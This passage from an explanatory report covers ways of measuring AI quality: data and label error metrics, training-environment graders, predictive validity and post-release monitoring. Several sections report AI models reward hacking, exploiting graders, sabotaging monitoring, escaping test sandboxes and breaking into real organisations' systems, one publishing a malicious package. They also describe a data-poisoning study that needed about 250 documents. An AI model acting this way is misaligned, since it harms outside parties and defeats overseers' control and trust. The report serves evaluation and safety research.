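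Deleting the five messages that are incomplete or old would raise completeness and currentness to 100 per cent but lower label accuracy to 60 per cent. It would also remove the only message labelled "fraud", so a program trained on the remaining five could not learn to use that label.

### Metrics that miss their target

Jung and colleagues tested whether the metrics respond to real faults by damaging a table of 1,000 hospital records. They recorded which values occurred in undamaged records, then counted any other value as inaccurate. When they put typing errors in half the cells of a column, this accuracy score fell by 0.49 on average. When they instead replaced half the values with others from the same column, it fell by only 0.004, because "Boston" counts as accurate even for a hospital in Chicago. A metric that penalizes repeated values rose by 0.38 when they added typing errors, because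 each misspelling created a unique value. That metric makes sense for identity numbers but not for city names.

A metric can also measure something other than what its name suggests. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards body, defines 18 metrics and applies eight of them to a set of 32,561 American census records. For "representation bias", it divides the share of women with incomes above $50,000 (10.9 per cent) by the same share for men (30.6 per cent) and gets 0.36. This ratio reflects a gap in income, not how well the data represent women. Only 33 per cent of the records are about women. Duplicating each woman's record would raise that share to about half but leave the ratio at 0.36.

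ETSI also gives the dataset's income labels a quality score of 100 per cent. The check covered only the 153 people whose capital gains alone exceeded $50,000, fewer than one record in 200. ETSI acknowledges that nobody can calculate the true accuracy of such data without an outside source such as tax records.

### Estimating label errors

The most direct way to estimate the label error rate is to have experts relabel a random sample. If they find 30 errors in 500 labels, the estimated error rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 8 per cent. When errors are rare, though, the experts spend most of their time checking correct labels.

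Confident learning saves time by using a model to choose which labels to check. The evaluator trains the model on part of the data and has it predict labels for the rest, then rotates the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw it. For each label $j$, the evaluator calculates the model's average confidence in $j$ on the $n_j$ items that carry that label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\,\text{labelled}\,j} \hat p_i(j).$$

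An item's label is suspect if the model's confidence in a different label is at least its average confidence in that label on items that carry it. For example, if the model's average confidence in "fraud" is 0.7 on messages labelled "fraud", a message labelled "refund" with a confidence of 0.85 in "fraud" goes to a reviewer.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied this method to ten famous test sets of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Human reviewers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. At least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 per cent were wrong in ImageNet's validation set of photographs.

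Those are minimum figures, because the reviewers checked only labels that had been flagged as possible errors. An evaluator can estimate how many errors were missed by checking a random sample of the other labels. Suppose a model flags 4,000 of 100,000 labels, and reviewers confirm that 2,000 of them are wrong. The reviewers then check a random 400 of the remaining 96,000 labels and find four errors, which suggests about 960 more errors in total. The estimated error rate rises from 2 to about 3 per cent, although an estimate based on four errors is rough.

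The 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and HLE-Physics found higher rates, about 16 and 43 per cent. The auditors counted flawed questions and unfair grading as well as wrong answers, so these rates don't show that labelling has become worse since 2021.

### Web-scale text

Part 2 does not distinguish between tables and unstructured data such as documents. But companies train language models on trillions of words, mostly without columns or labels, and some of the metrics are meaningless for such data.

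| Metric | Use on web-scale text |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Useful for information about each document, such as its source, date and licence. It has no clear meaning for the text, because nobody can list every document that ought to be there. |
| Label accuracy | Useful for the smaller sets of graded examples that developers use later in training. Most web text has no labels. |
| Currentness | Useful for topics such as tax rates, if the dates are right. An old novel is not a fault. |
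| Balance | Useful for languages and topics, but a program has to identify them and will make mistakes. |
| Duplication | Useful, and cheap to calculate for exact copies. |
| Factual accuracy | Practical only on a sample, because there is no reference text to compare with. |

The time a metric takes to compute also matters. Jung and colleagues ran most of their metrics on 41 million taxi trip records in under two minutes each. They estimated that the exception, which used a language model to judge whether each value was true, would take about two weeks.

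Sampling can estimate the quality of a large collection without a check of every document. The uncertainty of an estimated proportion depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection, so 1,000 random documents are enough to estimate the share of spam to within about 3 percentage points. However, sampling works badly for rare but serious faults.

### When a tiny share is enough

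Data poisoning is a fault in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden harmful behaviour. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a certain percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size.

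The largest training set was 43 times the size of the smallest, so its poisoned share was 43 times smaller, but the poisoning had much the same effect. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 99.996 per cent of the smallest set was clean and 99.9999 per cent of the largest. A buyer comparing those percentages would wrongly conclude that the larger model was safer from poisoning. For this risk, the number of poisoned documents is a better metric than their share.

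That many poisoned documents are hard to find by sampling. An inspector would need a random sample of about 72,000 documents from the smallest set, or 3.1 million from the largest, to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, and would still have to recognise it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset. Their largest model is small by current standards, so the number could be different for leading models. Shares can still be the right metric for some flaws, since a few hundred documents with spelling mistakes would probably make no difference among 260 million.

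### From data scores to model behaviour

A certifier would like to infer a system's behaviour from the quality of its data. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) called the relation between the two "notoriously complex and difficult to establish", and recent experiments have established only parts of it.

Jung and colleagues trained a program on synthetic patient records to predict which patients would fall. They then damaged a growing share of the cells in the records used to test it, deleting nursing notes, corrupting diagnosis codes and making some patients 100 years younger, as happens when a computer reads a birth year of 26 as 2026 instead of 1926. They measured the program's discrimination, which here means the chance that it ranked a patient who fell above one who did not.

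| Score | No added errors | 10% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.776 |
| Ages within the valid range | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Value completeness | 0.583 | 0.535 | 0.340 |
| Match with the usual distribution of values | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.949 |
| Record completeness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four data metrics fell with performance, but by very different amounts. A drop of 0.05 would be minor for the age metric but a sign of severe damage for the distribution metric. The fourth, record completeness, was useless because every record had at least one empty cell from the start. The program did well on data with a value completeness of only 0.583, so a score means little without a baseline from the same kind of data.

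The program learned only from undamaged records, so the experiment supports using such metrics to warn a hospital that its incoming records are getting worse. It does not show that a training set with low scores produces a bad model. Souly and colleagues changed the training data and measured the resulting models, and found that the share of bad documents did not predict the effect.

Finding out which data metrics matter for a given model requires training it several times on versions of the data that differ in one respect. That is very expensive for a large language model but cheap for the tax office's message sorter. The office could deliberately mislabel 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the training messages, retrain the sorter each time and count how many fraud reports it misses. The office would then know roughly how accurate its labels need to be.

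### When the data are secret

Outsiders can't calculate any of these metrics if a developer keeps its training data secret, as the companies behind leading models mostly do, so they have to rely on documentation. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions, such as why its makers created it, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it. A provenance record goes further by tracing where each part of the data came from and how people have changed it since.

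NIST is trying to standardise such documents. In July 2026 it released a draft called "Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation", with comments open until 16 September, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). This "zero draft" offers templates for describing datasets and models. NIST plans to submit it to a standards body as a proposal and expects it to change along the way. In an earlier version, the *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST asked which parts of the templates should be compulsory and how they should describe testing. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, wanted clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

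Evaluators can score documentation too. ETSI's lineage metric is the share of critical data elements whose origin and processing have a complete record. In its example, 95 of 100 elements have such a record, so the score is 95 per cent. A high score doesn't guarantee that the records are accurate or that the data is good.

Outsiders can test some claims about training data against the model's behaviour. If a supplier records that its training data end in June, but the chatbot can describe an event from August without searching the web, the record is wrong. OpenAI's search for contamination in SWE-bench Verified worked in a similar way. Such tests can disprove a record but not confirm it, because a model's outputs may show no sign of a document it learned from.

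An independent auditor with confidential access could provide better evidence by calculating the metrics on the supplier's computers and publishing only the results. The supplier could also publish the dataset's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The auditor could then check that the dataset matches the published hash, but could not confirm that the supplier trained the model only on that dataset.

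## Measuring the quality of training environments

An auditor can inspect a dataset before training starts. Current language models also learn from their own attempts at tasks, which do not exist until training is under way. For these, the auditor can inspect in advance the training environment, which produces and scores the attempts.

Suppose the tax office's supplier trains its chatbot to update taxpayers' records. The task is an instruction, such as to change a taxpayer's address. The simulated surroundings are a copy of the tax database filled with invented people, and the tools are the commands for searching and editing it. The grader is a program that checks the final record and awards 1 point if it contains the new address and 0 otherwise.

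The model attempts each task many times, and the training program adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the rewarded attempts becomes more likely. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments, explain that some common methods compare attempts at the same task. The model therefore learns nothing from a task if all its attempts pass or all of them fail. With a pass rate of $p$ and $k$ attempts, the chance of a mixture is

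$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model passes a task 2 per cent of the time, it has a 15 per cent chance of passing at least once in eight attempts and a 73 per cent chance in 64.

When NSCAI made its request in 2021, this kind of training was not yet central to language models. Barber and Denain trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that was trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. NSCAI also wanted digital test ranges that could use "digital twins", which are computer copies of physical systems. The simulated applications in which models now train are a similar idea.

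### What to measure

Each quality of an environment needs its own metric, and some are much easier to estimate than others.

| Quality | Possible metric | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Solvability | Share of tasks with an honest solution | Have a person or another model solve each task without seeing the answer |
| False acceptance | Share of wrong attempts that the grader passes | Have experts check a sample of wrong attempts |
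| False rejection | Share of right attempts that the grader fails | Run the grader on several known good solutions |
| Rewarded shortcuts | Share of rewarded attempts that skipped the intended work | Review the full record of a sample of rewarded attempts |
| Realism | Share of actions with the same result as in the real system | Replay recorded actions in both |
| Isolation | Number of open routes to real systems | Try to connect and to escape from inside |

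A task with a low pass rate may still be solvable. If a model fails all 128 attempts, its true pass rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. The right difficulty therefore depends on the model, and a set of tasks that was ideal for one model may be useless for a model released a year later.

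### The arithmetic of grader errors

A grader's error rates also have different consequences for different models. Let $t$ be the share of attempts that are right, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers is

$$\frac{a(1-t)}{a(1-t) + (1-r)t}.$$

The table shows the result for a grader that passes every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones.

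| Attempts that are right | Attempts rewarded | Rewards that go to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.6% |

The same environment works well for training a model that is right half the time and poorly for one that is right 2 per cent of the time. This is a problem for developers, because small grader errors do the most damage on hard tasks, which are also the ones models have the most left to learn from. With this grader, a model that never succeeded would still appear to pass 5 per cent of the time, which is above the minimum pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees look for.

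False rejections increase the share of rewards that go to wrong answers. If the grader rejects every right answer, as some tests in SWE-bench Verified nearly did, all the rewards go to wrong answers, however capable the model is.

The formula also assumes a constant false acceptance rate, which is unlikely during training. Suppose the tax office's grader checks only the address, and in 5 per cent of its wrong attempts the chatbot replaces the whole record with one that is blank except for the new address. Those attempts earn a point, so training makes the chatbot repeat the mistake more often, and the share of wrong attempts that pass rises. Developers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

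*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The model first learned from examples of which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent were wrong but acceptable to the grader, and 40 per cent were wrong and unacceptable. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, its score rose while its share of correct answers fell. When the experimenters checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model answered correctly more often and exploited the grader less. The task was very simple, but the experiment suggests that a developer can change what a model learns without checking every rewarded answer.

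### Audits by attack and by sampling

One way to audit a grader is to have a model attack it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An attack succeeded if the model's patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's own fix on the same inputs. One such patch changed the security settings only for the exact file names that appeared in the tests.

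Claude Sonnet 4's attacks succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks. The newer Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8 per cent, averaged over three runs. Both models had seen the first 30 lines of the real repair, and without them Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0 per cent. Some of the patches that differ from the real repair may be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the original rates to 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. These rates differ even though the tests were the same, so attack rates are comparable only if the attacker, its information and the definition of success are the same.

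*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. Three leading models were told to look for exploits but could not read the graders' code. They found at least one exploit in 22 per cent of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks (53 per cent) in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. An AI judge identified the exploits, and people audited its verdicts.

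Attacks show what a grader would accept from a model that is trying to cheat. An auditor can sample past attempts to find out what the grader has rewarded. Rajan examined 873 patches from SWE-smith, a public collection of attempts. Its makers kept these attempts because they passed the tests, then trained a coding model on them. Of the 873 patches, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the reference repair on a case that the bug report described. A model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong. The rate was 5.4 per cent in R2E-Gym and 2.3 per cent in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, two other training sets.

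These rates are shares of rewards, like those in the last column of the table above, so an auditor should not read them as false acceptance rates. If the grader rejected no right answers, a rate of 6.9 per cent would imply a false acceptance rate of 7.4 per cent for a model that was right half the time, but 0.8 per cent for one that was right a tenth of the time. The rates are also uncertain because no person labelled the patches. A second model reviewed the same SWE-smith differences and judged most of the same patches wrong, plus 32 others, which would raise the rate to 10.5 per cent.

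Comparing final answers misses some shortcuts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by Cursor, a coding-tool company, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. A model that read the full records classified 63 per cent of the successes as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Because a copied fix is correct, a grader that runs tests would accept it, and using that grader in training would reward searching for answers.

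An auditor can also test a grader without running a model, by damaging a correct answer in known ways. Rajan did this with 40 scientific tasks, replacing results with noise, shuffling rows or deleting values. The graders of 35 tasks rejected every clearly wrong version. One of the other five graders checked only the number of rows in each table and its minimum value, so it gave full reward to a table whose key results were missing. Attacks by models had not exposed any of these five faults, so the two methods are worth using together.

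Any of these audits may miss exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to build shortcuts into an environment so that a program can detect with certainty when a model takes one. A developer could run its usual detector on such an environment and count how many of the known exploits the detector catches.

### Repairing a grader without breaking it

Stricter tests, the obvious remedy, can reject correct answers. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the project's own fix. An AI judge was little help in choosing among the tests. It said that a test blocked an exploit in 61 cases that could be checked by running the test, and it was wrong in 30 of them.

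Zeng and colleagues check each repair more thoroughly. They first move the grader to a separate sandbox and copy in only the files the task needs, so that an agent cannot tamper with the grading program. One model then attacks the grader and another proposes a repair. The researchers keep the repair only if it passes a review, the repaired grader accepts a set of known good solutions, and a fresh model can solve the task honestly. The first model then attacks the grader again.

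On 102 tasks, Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded 69.9 per cent of the time before the repairs, 30.1 per cent after the grader was moved and 12.1 per cent at the end. Its honest success rate barely changed, from 93.1 to 91.2 per cent. The models that made the repairs were weaker than Opus 5, which is encouraging for developers who have to prepare environments for models they have not built yet. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, its attacks still succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, down from 99.3 per cent, so many graders still had faults that a well-informed attacker could find.

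### How exploitation spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat in training can also misbehave outside similar coding tasks, so grader errors can do more harm than wasting money. In one version of their experiment, they gave a model invented documents describing ways to exploit graders, then trained it on real coding environments where those exploits worked. The model learned to use the exploits and, according to Rogero, also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the environments did not call for any of this. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable worked better.

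In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four open models. They report that models often learned the exploits but that wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials in one test but disrupted a monitor in only 4 per cent in another. Two of the four models also became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's experiment had not shown. The exploits may therefore not account for the whole effect.

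Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) provides stronger evidence. Anthropic deliberately trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments that the company knew were exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

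Every environment in that experiment was exploitable, whereas ordinary training contains only some, so a developer cannot learn from it how many are too many. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of those in use for faults that included exploitable graders, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It allowed them back into training only after repairs. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, and flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have. A buyer cannot judge whether 1 per cent is safe or 10 per cent is dangerous until someone measures how misbehaviour changes with the share of exploitable environments.

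### Realism and isolation

Realism matters because a model may learn habits that work only in the copy. If the copied tax database accepts an address without a postcode and the real one rejects it, the chatbot will learn to leave postcodes out. Price is a rough sign of a copy's quality. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a simple website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, and one researcher told them that many cheap copies were too buggy to be useful. A better, more direct metric would be how often the results match when the supplier replays 1,000 edits by tax staff in both databases.

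Realism can conflict with isolation, because the most realistic surroundings are real ones. Isolation failed in several of Anthropic's security tests in 2026. Those tests used finished or nearly finished models and were not part of training, but test and training environments both depend on barriers between the model and the outside world.

Anthropic began looking for failures after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs took place in simulations built by a company called Irregular, which were supposed to be offline but were online.

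In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another run, a research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. A model facing a broken task may look for a way to finish it elsewhere, so solvability and isolation are connected.

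Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of isolation because a single run harmed several organisations. The count was also too low. Anthropic announced in September that its first search had missed a set of records, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, including some from training environments, and found no other case as serious. In July it had mostly blamed the test setup, but after further experiments it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

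A fault at one supplier can affect several developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular said that the problem was not a sandbox escape and that no issues remained open.

### Rules and disclosure

Anthropic now requires its training environments to meet an internal specification. After the April freeze, each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could return to training. When outside testers work with models that lack the usual security safeguards, Anthropic asks them to check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("do not use the internet"), because a statement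 that there is no internet may be false.

These are one company's rules, and the published version sets no maximum for a grader's error rates. Open projects are starting to develop some shared practices. For example, Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an early version of Zeng and colleagues' attack-and-repair method. But Barber and Denain found that people in the field disagree about where an "environment" ends and a "task" begins, so two developers who each report that 10 per cent of their environments are faulty may be counting different things.

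Outsiders can measure the quality of environments whose makers publish the tasks, graders and rewarded attempts. This can be inexpensive, as running Rajan's checks on the SWE-smith patches cost about $46 in model fees. Outsiders have little information about the leading companies' own environments. Golechha and colleagues had to build substitutes for Anthropic's environments because they did not know the details. Companies that sell environments often do not know how their customers use them. Anthropic was unusually candid in publishing its figure of over 10 per cent, but it did not say how many environments it checked, how the faults divided between types or how many its checks were likely to miss.

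Developers can give outsiders some access without making the material public. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents with wide access to records and staff, initially for eight weeks. Under a similar arrangement for training, an auditor could draw a random sample of rewarded attempts from the start, middle and end of a training run, have experts label them, and publish the share that were wrong at each stage without revealing any tasks.

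## Predicting what a system will do after release

Audits of a model, its data and its training environments happen before release, but the tax office wants to know what its chatbot will do once the public uses it. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast that behaviour. Keller and colleagues say it is an open question how well evaluations before release predict a system's functionality, risks and impacts afterwards. They also observe that evaluators often neglect measurement in the field.

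Such evidence is scarce, partly because outcomes take time to appear. Serious failures are also rare, so if an evaluator followed 20 chatbots for a year, most might have none, whatever their test scores. The companies that run the chatbots hold the records, and privacy law and commercial interest discourage them from sharing. Companies may also hold back systems that score badly, and then nobody learns how those systems would have behaved.

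Safeguards can reverse the ranking of two systems between testing and release. Suppose chatbot A gives harmful advice in 4 per cent of risky conversations during testing and chatbot B in 1 per cent. A's developer responds by adding a filter that stops 95 per cent of harmful answers, while B's filter stops half. Users then get harmful advice from A in 0.2 per cent of such conversations and from B in 0.5 per cent. The test measured the models correctly, but anyone who compared its scores with users' complaints would think it had ranked them wrongly. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by testing each product with its filter on, or by counting the answers that the filter blocks.

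### Bounds on rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. To show that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs about 474,000 trials to support the same claim.

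A system will pass such a test reliably only if its true failure rate is far below the claimed limit. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. The limit may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a chatbot that answers a million questions a day could fail ten times a day and still meet it.

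The formula also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses 40 per cent of them, the tester needs 500,000 clean trials instead of 300,000. A tester could reach 300,000 trials by asking 1,000 questions 300 times each, but if the chatbot always fails on certain questions and never on others, the repeats add no information and the bound is three in 1,000.

The most damaging assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of the test questions come from people who cannot pay their tax, but such people send 10 per cent of the questions after release. The 300,000 trials include only 3,000 of their questions, so even if the system passes every trial, it could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000 on questions like theirs. Those failures alone would amount to one in 10,000 across all questions after release, ten times the rate the tester meant to rule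 out. If the test had included no such questions, it would have set no limit on their failure rate.

Reweighting the test results can correct for a known difference in the mix of questions, but not for situations that nobody thought to include. Users also adapt: an attacker who finds a failure will exploit it again and tell others, so later requests no longer follow the same distribution as earlier ones. A model that responds to signs that it is being tested may also behave differently in use.

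A limited release avoids some of these problems. The tax office could let a small share of taxpayers use the chatbot while staff check every answer before it goes out. These trials take place under real conditions, but at 2,000 questions a day the office would need 150 days to collect 300,000, and the supplier might replace the model before then.

### Extrapolating from a smaller sample

Testers need fewer trials if they know where failures occur. If dangerous failures can happen only in the 1 per cent of conversations that mention debt, 3,000 trials without a failure on such conversations bound the failure rate at one in 1,000 for them and one in 100,000 overall. This is a hundredth of the trials that sampling from all conversations would require, but the reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the other 99 per cent are safe.

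Another approach uses information that a pass or fail throws away. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), estimated the probability that each test query would produce a particular harmful response. A query with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, yet it is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a trillion. They found that the largest probability in a set of queries rises predictably with the size of the set. One way to write the relation for $n$ queries is

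$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where the evaluator estimates $C$ and $k$ from the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a $10^{-8}$ probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-6}$. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of a million will have a probability of about $10^{-2.5}$, or 0.3 per cent. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have recorded no failures and so would not have revealed this risk.

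Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast harmful behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast does not provide a guaranteed bound, as the $3/n$ rule does when its assumptions hold. It fails if users make a new kind of request or if the curve changes shape beyond the tested range.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

After release, a system mostly does ordinary tasks, and a buyer wants to know which of them it can do. An average score is little help. A model that scores 80 per cent on a maths test may get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, and the average does not show whether a new question is easy or hard.

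*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question by the demands it makes. It uses 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it bundles together, since both can distort a test. A model may have memorised a common question, and ten easy sums that count as one question are harder to get right than a single sum, though they need no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

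For example, a system may be given a story in which Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, then asked where Sally will look for it. This question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. An evaluator can then compare a model's abilities with a new task's demands. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a task demands 4, the model will probably fail, however much it knows about the subject.

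The researchers trained a separate program for each model to estimate, from a question's 19 ratings, the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared these programs with a language model they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. The table shows how well each method distinguished right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages that give more weight to more accurate models.

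| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of demand ratings grows as questions become less familiar, which is the case that matters after release. The ratings' calibration error rose only from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned model's error was 0.12. Predictions worsened more for reasoning models. Discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

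The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the published version, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 preprint has similar numbers for these two models, 0.88 and 0.87, but they measure discrimination on familiar tasks, not accuracy. A program that always predicted success for o1, which answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, would be 84 per cent accurate but have a discrimination of only 0.5.

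Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above. The best models they tested still succeeded fairly often at that level, so the scales will need extending before they can separate today's leading models. The questions hardly cover agents, and the rubrics do not cover a system's tendencies, such as honesty or willingness to cause harm, although the researchers invite others to add them. Above all, the method predicts whether a model will answer a benchmark question correctly, so the 0.75 does not measure how accurately it forecasts harm to users.

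A follow-up, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions. This makes testing cheaper but does not show how well the scales predict results in real work. The tax office could find out by rating a few hundred past enquiries on the scales, predicting which ones the chatbot will get wrong, and having staff check its answers.

### Monitoring after release

Once taxpayers are using the chatbot, the office can measure what happens. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues explain why this is difficult. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories, and the table adds examples for the tax office.

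| Category | Question | What the tax office might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers that staff judge correct |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and response times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often taxpayers misunderstand an answer |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to obtain other people's records |
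| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Answers that disclose protected information |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people who struggle with forms get the refunds due to them |

Participants described a lack of trusted standards in all these areas, and some said it was often unclear what to monitor. A major obstacle to monitoring functionality is finding out whether an answer was right. The tax office may learn that the chatbot gave bad advice only when an inspector examines the taxpayer's return a year later. The office can notice at once that taxpayers have begun asking about a new law, a change known as data drift, but this does not show that the answers have got worse.

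Staff could grade 500 random answers each month. If 90 per cent are correct, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so they would notice a large fall in accuracy. They would learn almost nothing about rare disasters, because even 500 answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6 per cent.

Complaints cover far more conversations but are a biased sample. One workshop participant expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and another participant thought the databases depended heavily on news coverage. A rise in reported incidents may therefore reflect more failures, more users or more news coverage. At a minimum, an evaluator needs to know how many people used the system.

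The information is also split between developers, who may not know how customers use their models, and customers, who may not know what changed inside a model. Logs often contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent. Participants also saw little incentive for companies to report their own incidents.

Rao and colleagues found that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Their evidence consists of opinions and published remarks, so it identifies problems that practitioners meet but doesn't measure how common each one is or which monitoring methods work. NIST has continued with a focus on incidents, and in November 2026 it published the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring,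 collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for future work.

### Uplift and randomised trials

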